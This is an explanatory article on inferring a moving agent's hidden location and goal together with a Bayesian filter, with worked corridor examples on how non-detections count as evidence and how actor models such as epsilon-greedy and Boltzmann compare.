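# Inferring an agent's hidden state and goal together from a limited, moving viewpoint

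## The problem: inferring a goal from an incomplete view of another agent

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent, such as a person, robot or computer program, is trying to achieve from observations of its behaviour. An assembly-line robot has to do this to hand a worker the right part, and a self-driving car has to do it when a pedestrian reaches the kerb. Researchers have mostly studied observers that stay still and passively receive observations. Real observers often move, have sensors with limited range, and cannot see the agent for much of the time. They then have to estimate the agent's location as well as its goal.

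*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the difficulty with a small puzzle. An agent sets off across a map towards one of two boxes, one green and one purple. The observer knows where the agent starts and that it is heading for one of the boxes, but can't see it move. The observer can place only one monitor, and must decide which cell of the map to put it on. The monitor fires if the agent passes through that cell.

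A cell that the agent is almost certain to cross is a poor place for a monitor. Zhang and colleagues mark one such cell with a blue diamond. It lies on the best route to both boxes, so a monitor there would fire whichever box the agent wanted. They mark a more informative cell, on the way to the green box only, with a red heart. If a monitor there fires, the agent is very probably going to the green box. If it doesn't fire, that is evidence that the agent is going to the purple box.

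Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much:

P(goal | observation) = P(observation | goal) × P(goal) / P(observation)

The vertical bar means "given". P(goal) is the prior, the probability before the evidence. P(observation | goal) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if that were the goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the revised probability. With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

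Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two boxes start out equally likely and the monitor is on the heart cell, which an agent heading for green crosses 80% of the time and an agent heading for purple crosses 10% of the time. If the monitor fires, the odds on green rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If it doesn't fire, which happens 20% of the time for green and 90% for purple, the odds fall to 2:9, a probability of 18%. An observer that then names the likelier box will be right 85% of the time. If the monitor is instead on the diamond cell, which the agent crosses 95% of the time under either goal, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not the monitor fires, so the observer will be right only 50% of the time.

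Stretches of route like the one through the diamond are common. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian halfway through a road junction with four exits, whose path and heading so far fit two of them. At that moment, a recogniser should split its belief between those two exits. If it commits to one early and turns out to be correct, its final answer will not reveal that the evidence didn't support its early confidence.

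### The parts of the problem

The actor is the agent being observed. The observer is the agent making the inferences, and it has its own position and sensors. The other terms are defined below.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | s | Whatever about the actor changes over time and affects its behaviour, but which the observer does not see directly | The actor's current cell |
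| Goal | g | What the actor is trying to reach | The green or the purple box |
| Observer trajectory | u | The sequence of the observer's own states, such as positions and headings, which it knows | The monitor's cell, the same at every step |
| Observation | o | What the sensors report at one step | Fired or silent |
| Actor model | | The observer's assumption about how the actor moves from each state under each goal | The likely routes to each box |
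| Sensor model | | The probability of each observation for each pair of actor state and observer state | The monitor fires only when the actor is on its cell |

A report that the actor was nowhere in view is also an observation, called a non-detection. Much of the method's strength comes from using non-detections.

In Zhang and colleagues' formal version of the problem, the observer knows the map, the effect of each move the actor could make, and the list of candidate goals. It does not know the actor's policy, the rule by which the actor picks its moves, so it has to use an actor model instead. Unlike in the puzzle, the observer also does not know where the actor starts, which makes the formal version harder in that respect.

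What the observer keeps is a joint belief, a probability for every pair of hidden state and goal:

j(s, g) = P(s, g | all observations and observer states so far)

Summing the joint belief j over all the hidden states gives the goal belief b(g), which is usually what the observer wants. The joint belief is a table that can get large. On a 20 × 20 grid with four possible headings and three candidate goals, it has up to 4,800 entries.

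Zhang and colleagues also call s the actor's "internal state", but in their experiments it consists only of the cell the actor occupies and the direction it faces. Anschel and Keren add velocity. Other work includes less visible things in the state. In *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019), an actor walks round a room visiting task stations, the last of which is its goal. The observer can see where the actor is when the two are in line of sight, but it never sees which stations the actor still has to visit, and that set determines where the actor goes next.

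A cook making soup picks up an onion, chops it and puts it on to cook. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) treat the number of steps the cook has completed as unknown and sum over every possible number. In *Too many cooks* (2020), each agent keeps a probability distribution over which subtask every agent, including itself, is working on.

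The hidden state can also include the actor's beliefs. If someone is walking towards a café that closed last week, an observer can make sense of this only by allowing that the walker thinks it is open. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, point out that when the actor and observer have different beliefs about the world, the observer needs a separate model of what the actor believes.

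### Why the state and the goal go together

An actor's goal shapes its movement, and that movement is the observer's only evidence of the goal. Once the observer loses sight of the actor, it needs to know the actor's goal to guess its position, and vice versa. The observer can avoid this circular problem by scoring each combination of goal and position ("it wants green and is on the left road by now") instead of scoring goals and positions separately.

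A small example shows why it helps to infer an actor's location and goal together. An actor disappears behind a building with a road leading out on each side, the left one towards green and the right one towards purple. Actors usually, but not always, take the road towards their goal. After a few steps, the observer assigns 45% probability to "wants green, on the left road", 45% to "wants purple, on the right road", and 5% to each of the two mismatched pairs. It then has a clear view down the left road and sees nobody, which rules out both left-road possibilities. The remaining 5% for green and 45% for purple rescale to 10% and 90%.

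Suppose the observer had kept separate lists of probabilities for the road and the goal, each split 50–50 before looking. Seeing the left road empty would have shown which road the actor was on, but it would not have changed the goal probabilities, because separate lists don't record how the two are related.

The same goes for timing in the monitor puzzle. The lack of a signal from the heart cell is evidence against green only if an actor heading for green should have reached that cell by now, so after two steps it is not yet evidence.

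There is also a more technical reason to treat the goal as part of the hidden state. A process has the Markov property when the next state depends only on the present one and on any action the agent takes, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. The actor's position alone usually lacks this property. If the actor passed up the turning for the purple box two steps before a crossroads, that is evidence about which box it wants, and so about which way it will turn next. Once the state includes the goal, the earlier step adds no information. If we know that the actor wants the green box, knowing how it reached the crossroads doesn't help us predict its next turn. Amato and Baisero define the state as the observer's state, the actor's state and the actor's goal, which never changes.

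The observer does not have to store its past observations, because the current joint belief already contains everything in them that is relevant to what happens next. Once the observer has updated the table with a new observation, it can discard that observation.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The standard model for acting on this kind of running estimate is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it with a robot finding its way round an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. It might be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single best guess would leave out one of these possibilities, so the robot keeps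 a probability for every place it could be. This distribution is called its belief state.

A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a set of observations with their probabilities in each state, and a reward for each action in each state. At every step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the state. A solution is a policy that picks an action for any belief the agent can hold.

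Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example in which a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The robot can recognise the goal cell, but the other three look alike. It starts with a one-third chance of being in each of those three, and its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for cells one, two and four become 10%, 45% and 45%. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and now puts 74% on cell four, at the east end. It now has a fairly good idea of where it is, even though it has not seen the goal.

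The reward matters because an agent can sometimes do better by giving up some reward to gather information. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) uses the tiger problem as its running example. An agent faces two doors, one hiding treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and lets it hear the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at once loses 45 points on average. After listening once, opening the door that sounds safer still loses 6.5 on average. After hearing the tiger on the same side twice, the agent is 97% sure where it is and gains about 6.7 on average by opening the other door, so it does better by giving up a few points to listen first.

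In goal recognition, the observer takes the place of the robot, and the actor is part of the world the observer is uncertain about. The observer can move itself but cannot steer the actor. Its movements change what it sees next, an idea that Amato and Baisero brought into goal recognition in 2019.

In much of the goal recognition literature, partial observability means that some of the actor's actions are missing from the record. For example, a recogniser might receive "pick up onion" and then "cook", both accurate, but not the chopping in between. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes this usage from the POMDP one. In a POMDP, an observation arrives at every step, though it may be wrong or may report that nothing was seen. The observer can update its belief from such a non-detection because the POMDP includes a sensor model, but a missing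 action carries no information unless someone has modelled why it is missing.

Masters and Vered found that researchers also use "noise" inconsistently, some for reports of events that never happened and others for roundabout routes the actor really took. In the joint belief, false reports belong in the sensor model and roundabout routes in the actor model. An observer that allows for only one of them will misread the other.

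### Standing assumptions

Masters and Vered count 20 assumptions that goal recognition researchers commonly make, often without stating them, and mark the defaults that seem to apply when a paper doesn't specify otherwise. Zhang and colleagues drop several of these defaults. Their general framework allows for failed moves and sensor errors, and it handles observations as they arrive. The method still depends heavily on four remaining assumptions.

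- The observer has a complete list of candidate goals. Bayes' rule only shares out probability among the hypotheses it starts with. If the actor is going somewhere that is not on the list, the observer may still become very sure of one of the wrong answers.
- The goal stays the same for the whole episode. If the actor changes its mind, the early evidence points to a goal it has abandoned. Baker and colleagues modelled changing goals in 2005, but Masters and Vered judged in 2021 that the idea had not caught on.
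- The observer knows the dynamics, meaning what each move does on this map. It does not have to know which move the actor will choose. Anschel and Keren avoid writing the dynamics down by hand and learn them from recorded trajectories, although their method still has to train in the same environment where it will run.
- The actor takes no account of the observer. This is the keyhole assumption, after someone watching through a keyhole.

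Anschel and Keren (November 2026) still assume a finite, known list of candidate goals, a static environment and the keyhole condition. They also assume that the actor is heading for one of those goals rather than wandering.

Of the four assumptions, the keyhole assumption is the hardest to reconcile with an observer that moves around. Masters and Vered's survey defines it as an actor "unaware of, or unaffected by" observation, while Zhang and colleagues write "and" instead of "or". Mathematically, the actor only has to be unaffected. The assumption therefore holds for a pedestrian who notices the camera but ignores it, and for a vehicle under a high-altitude drone, which is Zhang and colleagues' example. It fails for a worker who steps aside to let the robot past, or an intruder who keeps out of its sight. With the intruder, an empty view depends partly on where the observer chose to stand,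 and an actor model that includes only the actor's state and goal cannot represent that.

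## Updating the belief over state and goal, step by step

With the time steps numbered from 0, the joint belief at step t is:

jₜ(s, g) = P(sₜ = s, g | o₀:ₜ, u₀:ₜ)

Here sₜ is the actor's state at step t, o₀:ₜ stands for the observations from step 0 to step t, and u₀:ₜ is the observer's trajectory over the same steps.

A recursion turns the previous step's table into the current one, using only the latest observation and the observer's latest position. This avoids listing every path the actor could have taken and scoring each one against everything the observer has recorded. An actor with three possible moves at each step has about 3.5 billion possible paths after 20 steps.

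This recursion is the standard Bayesian filter. Särkkä's *Lecture 3* slides on filtering derive it for a single hidden quantity that changes over time. For goal recognition, the observer treats the pair (s, g) as that quantity.

### The recursion and its assumptions

The observer starts with a prior, P(s₀, g), which gives a probability to every pair of starting state and goal. If it has no reason to connect the two, it can multiply a prior over cells by a prior over goals. It doesn't have to, though. In an office, someone who starts near the lifts may be more likely to be leaving the building. The first observation then gives the initial belief:

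j₀(s, g) ∝ P(o₀ | s, u₀) × P(s₀ = s, g)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," so the observer computes the right-hand side for every pair and rescales the results to add up to 1.

This line assumes that the observer's starting position carries no information about the actor. In the grid experiments of Zhang and colleagues it does carry some, because they place the observer a set number of cells from the actor, facing the actor. An observer that knew this could have ruled out most of the map before its first observation, but Zhang and colleagues tell theirs only the candidate goals.

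At each later step, the observer first predicts where the actor has gone:

pₜ(s, g) = Σₛ′ P(s | s′, g) × jₜ₋₁(s′, g)

The sum runs over every state s′ the actor could have been in one step earlier. For each s′, the observer multiplies the probability that the actor was there by the actor model's probability that it would then move to s.

Splitting the prediction into a sum over previous states is always valid, but using such a simple movement probability requires three assumptions. The Markov property lets the observer ignore its earlier observations once it conditions on the actor's previous state and goal. The keyhole assumption lets it ignore its own position, since the actor doesn't respond to it. The third assumption is that the goal is fixed, so the same g appears on both sides. Amato and Baisero write this assumption as a factor that is 1 if the goal is unchanged and 0 otherwise. If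 the actor could change its goal, the observer would also have to sum over previous goals.

Prediction alone never changes the belief over goals, because it moves probability between cells under each goal but not from one goal to another. Without new observations, the observer therefore becomes less sure where the actor is and learns nothing about the actor's goal.

The observer has meanwhile moved to uₜ. To go on, it needs its prediction to stay the same once it takes its new position into account:

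P(sₜ, g | o₀:ₜ₋₁, u₀:ₜ) = P(sₜ, g | o₀:ₜ₋₁, u₀:ₜ₋₁)

This equality means that the observer's latest move must give no clue to the actor's state or goal. Zhang and colleagues use the equality without stating it. It can fail, and it is the easiest of the assumptions to overlook.

Next, the observer corrects the prediction with the new observation, using Bayes' rule:

jₜ(s, g) = P(oₜ | s, uₜ) × pₜ(s, g) / Zₜ

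The update assumes that the sensor reading depends only on where the actor and observer are now. Given those positions, neither the goal nor any earlier reading affects the current reading. A smeared lens would break this assumption because it causes one miss after another.

Zₜ is the sum of P(oₜ | s, uₜ) × pₜ(s, g) over all pairs (s, g). Dividing by it makes the new table add up to 1 and requires no further assumption. Zₜ is also the probability of this observation, as predicted by the observer's models before it arrived, so a run of very small values suggests that one of the models is wrong. If Zₜ is exactly zero, the observation was impossible under the models, and the update cannot continue. Even when Zₜ is positive, if every state under one goal drops to zero, that goal's probability stays at zero from then on, because prediction moves no probability between goals.

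Finally, the observer adds up the states to get the goal belief, which needs no assumption at all:

bₜ(g) = Σₛ jₜ(s, g)

The update is simpler for an observer that sees every action, like the passive observer in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). This observer lists every combination of goal and starting state, and after each action it multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of that action under that combination. Because the environment is deterministic, each combination leads to exactly one current state, so the observer doesn't have to sum over previous states. An observer that loses sight of the actor does have to, because several paths could have led to the same state.

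### An example in a corridor

In this example, an actor moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The actor starts in cell 3, and the observer knows this. The actor wants to reach either cell 1 (goal L) or cell 5 (goal R), and the two are equally likely. At each step, it moves one cell towards its goal with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.1 and moves one cell away with probability 0.1. The observer can aim a sensor at one cell. The sensor fires with probability 0.9 if the actor is in that cell and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

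The actor takes one step. If it wants L, it is now in cell 2 with probability 0.8 and in cells 3 and 4 with probability 0.1 each. If it wants R, the probabilities for cells 2 and 4 are swapped. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior of 0.5 for each goal gives the predicted columns of the table below.

The observer has aimed the sensor at cell 4, and it stays silent. Silence has probability 0.1 if the actor is in cell 4 and 0.95 if it is elsewhere, so the observer multiplies the cell 4 entries by 0.1 and all the others by 0.95:

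L: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.4325

R: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.1350

These add up to 0.5675, which is Zₜ. Dividing each entry by it gives the new joint belief.

| Actor's cell | L, predicted | R, predicted | L, after silence | R, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.670 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.009 | 0.070 |
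| Goal belief | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.762 | 0.238 |

So the probability of L has gone from 0.5 to 0.762, although the sensor has detected nothing.

If the sensor had fired, the observer would have multiplied the cell 4 entries by 0.9 and the others by 0.05. The totals would have been 0.0675 for L and 0.365 for R, which normalize to a probability of 0.844 for R.

If the observer had aimed at cell 3 instead, silence would have left the goal belief at exactly 0.5, because the actor is equally likely to be in cell 3 under either goal. The probability that the actor is in cell 3 would still have dropped from 10% to about 1%.

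Before the observer looks at cell 4, it gives L a probability of 0.5. The sensor will stay silent with probability 0.5675, which would raise L to 0.762, or fire with probability 0.4325, which would lower L to 0.156. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.5. The observer can therefore expect an observation to make it surer, but not to favour a particular goal. When Amato and Baisero simulated 1,000 episodes in each of their test domains, the observer's average uncertainty about the goal never rose from one step to the next. In a single episode, uncertainty can rise and the belief can shift towards the wrong goal.

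### Non-detections as evidence

How much a silence matters depends on how strongly the observer expected to find the actor in the watched cell. Let q be the probability, under a given goal, that the actor is in that cell. With the corridor's sensor,

P(silence | goal) = 0.95 − 0.85 × q

For cell 4, q is 0.1 under L and 0.8 under R, so silence has probability 0.865 under L and 0.27 under R. Silence therefore multiplies the odds on L by 3.2. A firing is stronger evidence and multiplies the odds on R by 5.4. With a worse sensor, both factors would be closer to 1. If the sensor fired equally often whether or not the actor was there, neither result would change the odds.

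Suppose the observer keeps the sensor on cell 4 for a second step and hears silence again. The probability of L rises only from 0.762 to 0.815. An actor heading for R could well have passed through cell 4 and reached cell 5 by now, so its absence from cell 4 is less surprising.

LeGrand and Ferrari (2022), in *Split Happens!*, treat the absence of a detection as "negative information" about an object's position. They note that tracking programs typically stop following an object once it leaves the sensor's field of view. This is reasonable if the sensor covers the whole area of interest, but it throws away information if the sensor sees only a small part and has to move around. If a sensor that never misses detects nothing, the tracker removes all the probability inside the field of view and rescales the rest. The field of view depends on the sensor's own position, orientation and zoom, so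 the observer has to keep track of uₜ.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps in goal recognition. They gave the same sequences of observations to the joint update and to a passive recogniser that used only the sightings. The joint update did better at every grid size and starting distance they tried, with each of the four algorithms used to steer the observer. They attribute the improvement mainly to the non-detections. That is plausible, but the two methods also model the actor differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the non-detections.

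The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, relied on the same calculation. After two years without success, the French accident investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to work out where the wreck was likely to be. As *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes, the team represented its prior by 75,000 possible locations. It then applied the correction step to each unsuccessful search, with "nothing found" as the observation, by multiplying each location's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there and rescaling the weights.

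One of those searches was for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders. Allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed them, Stone and colleagues put the probability of detecting a beacon within range at 77%, so hearing nothing reduced the weight of locations near the ships' tracks to 23% of what it had been. They had doubts about the beacons, so they drew up a second map assuming that neither had worked. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011 after about a week, in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that the second map had given a high probability. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal.

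Stone and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to compute a joint distribution over beacon failure and wreck location. The beacons' condition plays the same role here as the actor's goal, because it is hidden, stays fixed, and changes what the evidence means. Their figures imply a 16% chance, before the search, that neither beacon was working. If the wreck was within range of the ships, hearing no signal raises that chance to about 70%. If it was out of range, the chance stays at 16%. The team had one map for each assumption about the beacons, and could have used a joint distribution to decide how much weight to give each map.

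### Why two separate distributions are not enough

An observer that keeps separate lists for the actor's position and its goal can miss evidence, as the two-road example showed. It can also misread a clear sighting, as the second step in the corridor shows.

After the silence from cell 4, the observer clearly sees the actor in cell 4 after all. This observation has probability 1 if the actor is in cell 4 and 0 if it is anywhere else. The actor must have either stayed in cell 3 and then moved right, or moved right and then stayed in cell 4.

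| Path | Probability under L | Probability under R | Probability of silence at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.95 |
| 3, 4, 4 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.10 |

Weighting each path by the probability of the silence gives 0.0105 for L and 0.084 for R, a ratio of 1 to 8, so the probability of L is 1/9, or 0.111. The recursion gives the same answer by multiplying the after-silence entries for cells 3 and 4 by the probabilities of moving to or staying in cell 4, then rescaling.

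The silence doesn't affect this result, because each path is eight times as likely under R as under L, however the silence divides the weight between the paths. The silence had raised the probability of L only by making it more likely that the actor was in cell 2. Once the observer knows that the actor was never there, updating the joint belief automatically removes that evidence for L.

Now take an observer that keeps the two lists. After the silence, its goal list has L at 0.762 and R at 0.238, and its position list has cells 2, 3 and 4 at 0.753, 0.167 and 0.079. When it sees the actor in cell 4, it works out how likely that was under each goal, using the same position list for both:

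L: 0.762 × (0.167 × 0.1 + 0.079 × 0.1) = 0.0188

R: 0.238 × (0.167 × 0.8 + 0.079 × 0.1) = 0.0337

This gives L a probability of 0.358, more than three times the correct figure. The observer has assumed that an actor heading for R was in cell 2 with probability 0.753. In the joint belief, that probability is 0.352 for an actor heading for R and 0.879 for one heading for L. The sighting should have multiplied the odds on R by about 26, but with the shared position list it multiplied them by less than 6.

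Both observers now know exactly where the actor is, but the one with two lists has odds on L that are about 4.5 times too high. The next observation won't reduce this error, because it will multiply both observers' odds by the same number. A clear sighting corrects a mistaken belief about position, but a mistaken belief about the goal lasts until enough new evidence outweighs it.

A separate list of position probabilities for each goal would solve the problem, but those lists and the goal probabilities together contain the same information as the joint table.

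In other settings, splitting a belief into parts can work well. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) uses this approach for systems with too many variables to track jointly, such as several cars on a motorway. Each split adds some error, but random changes in the system make old errors fade. If each split adds an error of at most ε, and at least a fraction γ of the old error fades at each step, the total expected error stays below ε/γ.

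The fraction γ measures how little the system's next state depends on its current one. Boyen and Koller calculate how much the possible next states overlap for each pair of starting states, and set γ to the smallest overlap. If the goal is part of the state and never changes, a state with goal L and a state with goal R have no next state in common. Their overlap is zero, so γ is zero and the bound is infinite. Boyen and Koller's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though errors won't necessarily build up in every problem with a fixed goal.

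### Why the observer can take its own movements as given

The joint belief is conditional on the observer's trajectory, which the observer chose partly in response to what it had already seen. This might seem to bias the result, such as when an observer that suspects R keeps looking at cells on the way to R.

To see why there is usually no bias, write out the probability of everything that happens up to step t, including the observer's movements:

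P(s₀:ₜ, g, o₀:ₜ, u₀:ₜ) = C × P(s₀, g) × P(o₀ | s₀, u₀) × ∏ₖ P(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, g) × P(oₖ | sₖ, uₖ)

C = P(u₀) × ∏ₖ P(uₖ | o₀:ₖ₋₁, u₀:ₖ₋₁)

The symbol ∏ₖ means that the terms for every step from 1 to t are multiplied together. Each term in C is the probability that the observer goes to uₖ, given what it has seen and where it has been. These probabilities don't depend on the actor's state or goal, so C is the same for every path and every goal. C therefore cancels when Bayes' rule divides the probability of each hypothesis by the sum over all hypotheses.

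Suppose the observer in the corridor picks its target at random, choosing cell 4 with probability 0.9. The silence from cell 4 then has weight 0.9 × 0.4325 for L and 0.9 × 0.135 for R. The 0.9s cancel, so the probability of L is still 0.762. In *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Malikopoulos (2022) proves the general result that, for a controller that acts on its own past observations and actions, the belief about the hidden state depends on what the controller did and saw, not on the rule it followed.

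An observer may therefore look wherever it likes, even if it is only trying to confirm a hunch. It may learn slowly, but its belief will still be correct as long as it updates on every look, including those where it finds nothing.

The cancellation fails if whoever chose the observer's movements knew something that is not in the observer's record. Suppose a human operator knows the actor's goal and aims the sensor. The operator picks cell 4 with probability 0.9 if the goal is R, but only 0.1 if it is L. The sensor stays silent. The weights are now 0.1 × 0.4325 for L and 0.9 × 0.135 for R, so the probability of L is 0.263. It was 0.762 after the same silence from the same cell when the observer aimed the sensor. The probability is lower here because the operator's choice is evidence for R, and that evidence is stronger than the silence's evidence for L.

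*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with a robot car that learns from recordings of human drivers. The drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross. The robot's camera has a narrower view and captures the person only once they are in front of the car. In the recordings, braking therefore seems to make people appear, and a robot trying to avoid collisions might conclude that it should never brake.

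Observers can also make the opposite mistake and treat their own uninformed choices as if an expert had made them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without being told, so it picks a box at random. If it treats this choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the correct probability is still one half. The paper shows that the mistake comes from including an extra factor in Bayes' rule, the probability of the choice given where the prize is, which belongs there only if the chooser knew the prize's location. In the corridor, an observer that had learned to imitate the operator but did its own aiming should give L a probability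 of 0.762 after the silence. If it included the operator's factor, it would get 0.263.

The record can also be incomplete. Suppose the observer always starts by watching cell 4, stays there if the sensor fires and switches to cell 2 if it doesn't. The log shows where the sensor was aimed but is missing the first reading. The switch to cell 2 shows that the sensor didn't fire, and is therefore evidence for L. A recogniser that deletes non-detections but keeps the observer's movements has a log like this.

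The actor might also get in the observer's way. If a robot observer tries to enter a cell and fails because the actor is standing there, it can infer the actor's location from its unchanged position. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the observer's next position depends only on its current position and its action. When this assumption doesn't hold, the observer can treat the failed move as another observation and include it in the sensor model.

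### The cost of one exact update

Let S be the number of actor states, G the number of goals and K the largest number of states the actor can reach from any one state in one step. For the prediction, the observer passes the probability in each of the table's S × G entries on to at most K successors, which takes up to S × G × K multiplications and as many additions. The correction, the rescaling and the final sum each go through the table about once. The number of operations per update therefore grows in proportion to S × G × K and doesn't increase as more steps are observed.

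In the corridor, each prediction takes at most 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 multiplications. On a 20 × 20 grid with a table of 4,800 entries and four possible moves, it takes at most 19,200. A program that ignored the limit on the actor's movement and checked every pair of states would need 7.68 million. In Amato and Baisero's corridor, the actor has 22 possible states and 21 possible goals, and each combination of state and goal leads to only one next state, so 462 multiplications are enough.

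Because the goal doesn't change, the observer doesn't have to consider moves from one goal to another, which would multiply the computation by up to another factor of G. The observer also knows its own position, so the table can be smaller, with no entries for the observer's possible positions. The observer must recompute the sensor probabilities whenever it moves, but only once for each actor state, since they don't depend on the goal.

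Exact updating usually becomes impractical because there are too many states. The number of states multiplies with each new thing the observer has to track about the actor. In Amato and Baisero's room with four task stations, each position has up to 16 sets of stations still to visit. With 20 stations, there would be about a million.

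## Modelling how the actor behaves under each goal

To predict where the actor has gone, the observer needs the probability of every possible move under each goal. Zhang and colleagues build this probability from two parts:

P(s | s′, g) = Σₐ P(s | s′, a) × π̂(a | s′, g)

Here s′ is the actor's previous state, a is an action and P(s | s′, a) is the dynamics. The observer's guess at the actor's policy is π̂(a | s′, g), which gives how often an actor in state s′ with goal g would choose action a.

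Everything the observer learns about the goal from the actor's movement depends on π̂. If π̂ were the same for every goal, the observer could still track the actor's position, but no movement would be evidence for one goal over another.

### Optimal plans with occasional random moves

The strictest actor model assumes that the actor always takes an optimal route. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how this assumption fails in an example called Noisy Walk. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11 × 11 grid, wanders a little, and ends at one of six possible goals. Its path fits no optimal route to any of them. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method kept a goal only if some optimal plan fitted the observations, so it would have ruled out all six, including the one the agent reached. In the joint belief, with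 a perfect sensor, Zₜ would drop to zero and the update would stop.

An epsilon-greedy model avoids this by allowing random moves. The actor takes the best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random from all actions, including the best one. With four actions, one of them best, and ε = 0.2, the best action has probability 0.85 and each of the others has 0.05.

This model takes little compute because the observer needs only the best action in each state under each goal, which it can work out before the episode starts. The model also limits how much one action can shift the odds between two goals, in this case to a factor of 17. Its weakness is that it treats all mistakes alike, so an action that makes the route one step longer is as unlikely as one that makes it ten steps longer.

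Zhang and colleagues gave their observer an epsilon-greedy model that did not match how the actors behaved. Each actor followed the best route on a private cost map, so it seemed to an outsider to take detours. On the small grid, with the observer starting three cells away, the joint belief still assigned more than half its probability to the true goal at the end of 82% of episodes.

### The Boltzmann rule

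The Boltzmann rule makes worse mistakes less likely than small ones:

π̂(a | s, g) = exp(−β × C(s, a, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(−β × C(s, a′, g))

C(s, a, g) is the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the lowest-cost route to goal g. β sets how strictly the actor minimises cost. At β = 0 the actor chooses actions at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing a lowest-cost action. If one action costs Δ more than another, the actor is less likely to choose it by a factor of exp(βΔ).

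Suppose the actor is in cell 3 of the corridor and wants to reach cell 1, and each step or pause counts as one move. The journey takes 2 moves if the actor steps left now, 3 if it stays put and 4 if it steps right. The probabilities of these three actions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with β = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with β = 2.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes this model as widely used in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control a machine together. The paper scores each action by how much it reduces the machine's straight-line distance to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. This requires no route planner, but when a wall blocks the direct path, the correct first move may lead away from the goal and so get a poor score.

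Ramírez and Geffner apply the rule to whole plans. For each goal, they find the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Δ is the first plan's cost minus the second's, and the probability of the observations under that goal is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). After six steps of the Noisy Walk, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C. With β = 1, the path is about 7.5 times as likely under C as under A.

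This takes only two runs of a planner per goal, but it ignores how many plans there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half instead of one quarter. Computing the joint belief doesn't require this shortcut, because the prediction step adds up all the paths that lead to each state.

### What overconfidence costs

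With movement probabilities of 0.8 towards the goal and 0.1 away from it, one step to the right in the corridor multiplies the odds in favour of R by 8. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, it multiplies them by 98. Under the Boltzmann rule, this change corresponds to raising β from about 1.0 to 2.3.

Suppose the actor actually moves with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the observer sees it clearly. When the actor first leaves its starting cell, it goes the right way eight times out of nine. An observer with the correct model is then 89% sure of the goal, which matches how often it is right. An observer with the stricter model picks the same goal but is 99% sure. If both act once they are 95% sure, the observer with the stricter model acts immediately and is wrong in one case out of nine. The observer with the correct model waits until the actor has taken two more steps one way than the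 other, when the odds are 64 to 1.

The same error makes non-detections look like stronger evidence for L than they are. Not detecting the actor in cell 4 after one step should multiply the odds on L by 3.2. The stricter model gives an actor heading for R a 98% chance of being in cell 4, so it multiplies the odds by 8 instead.

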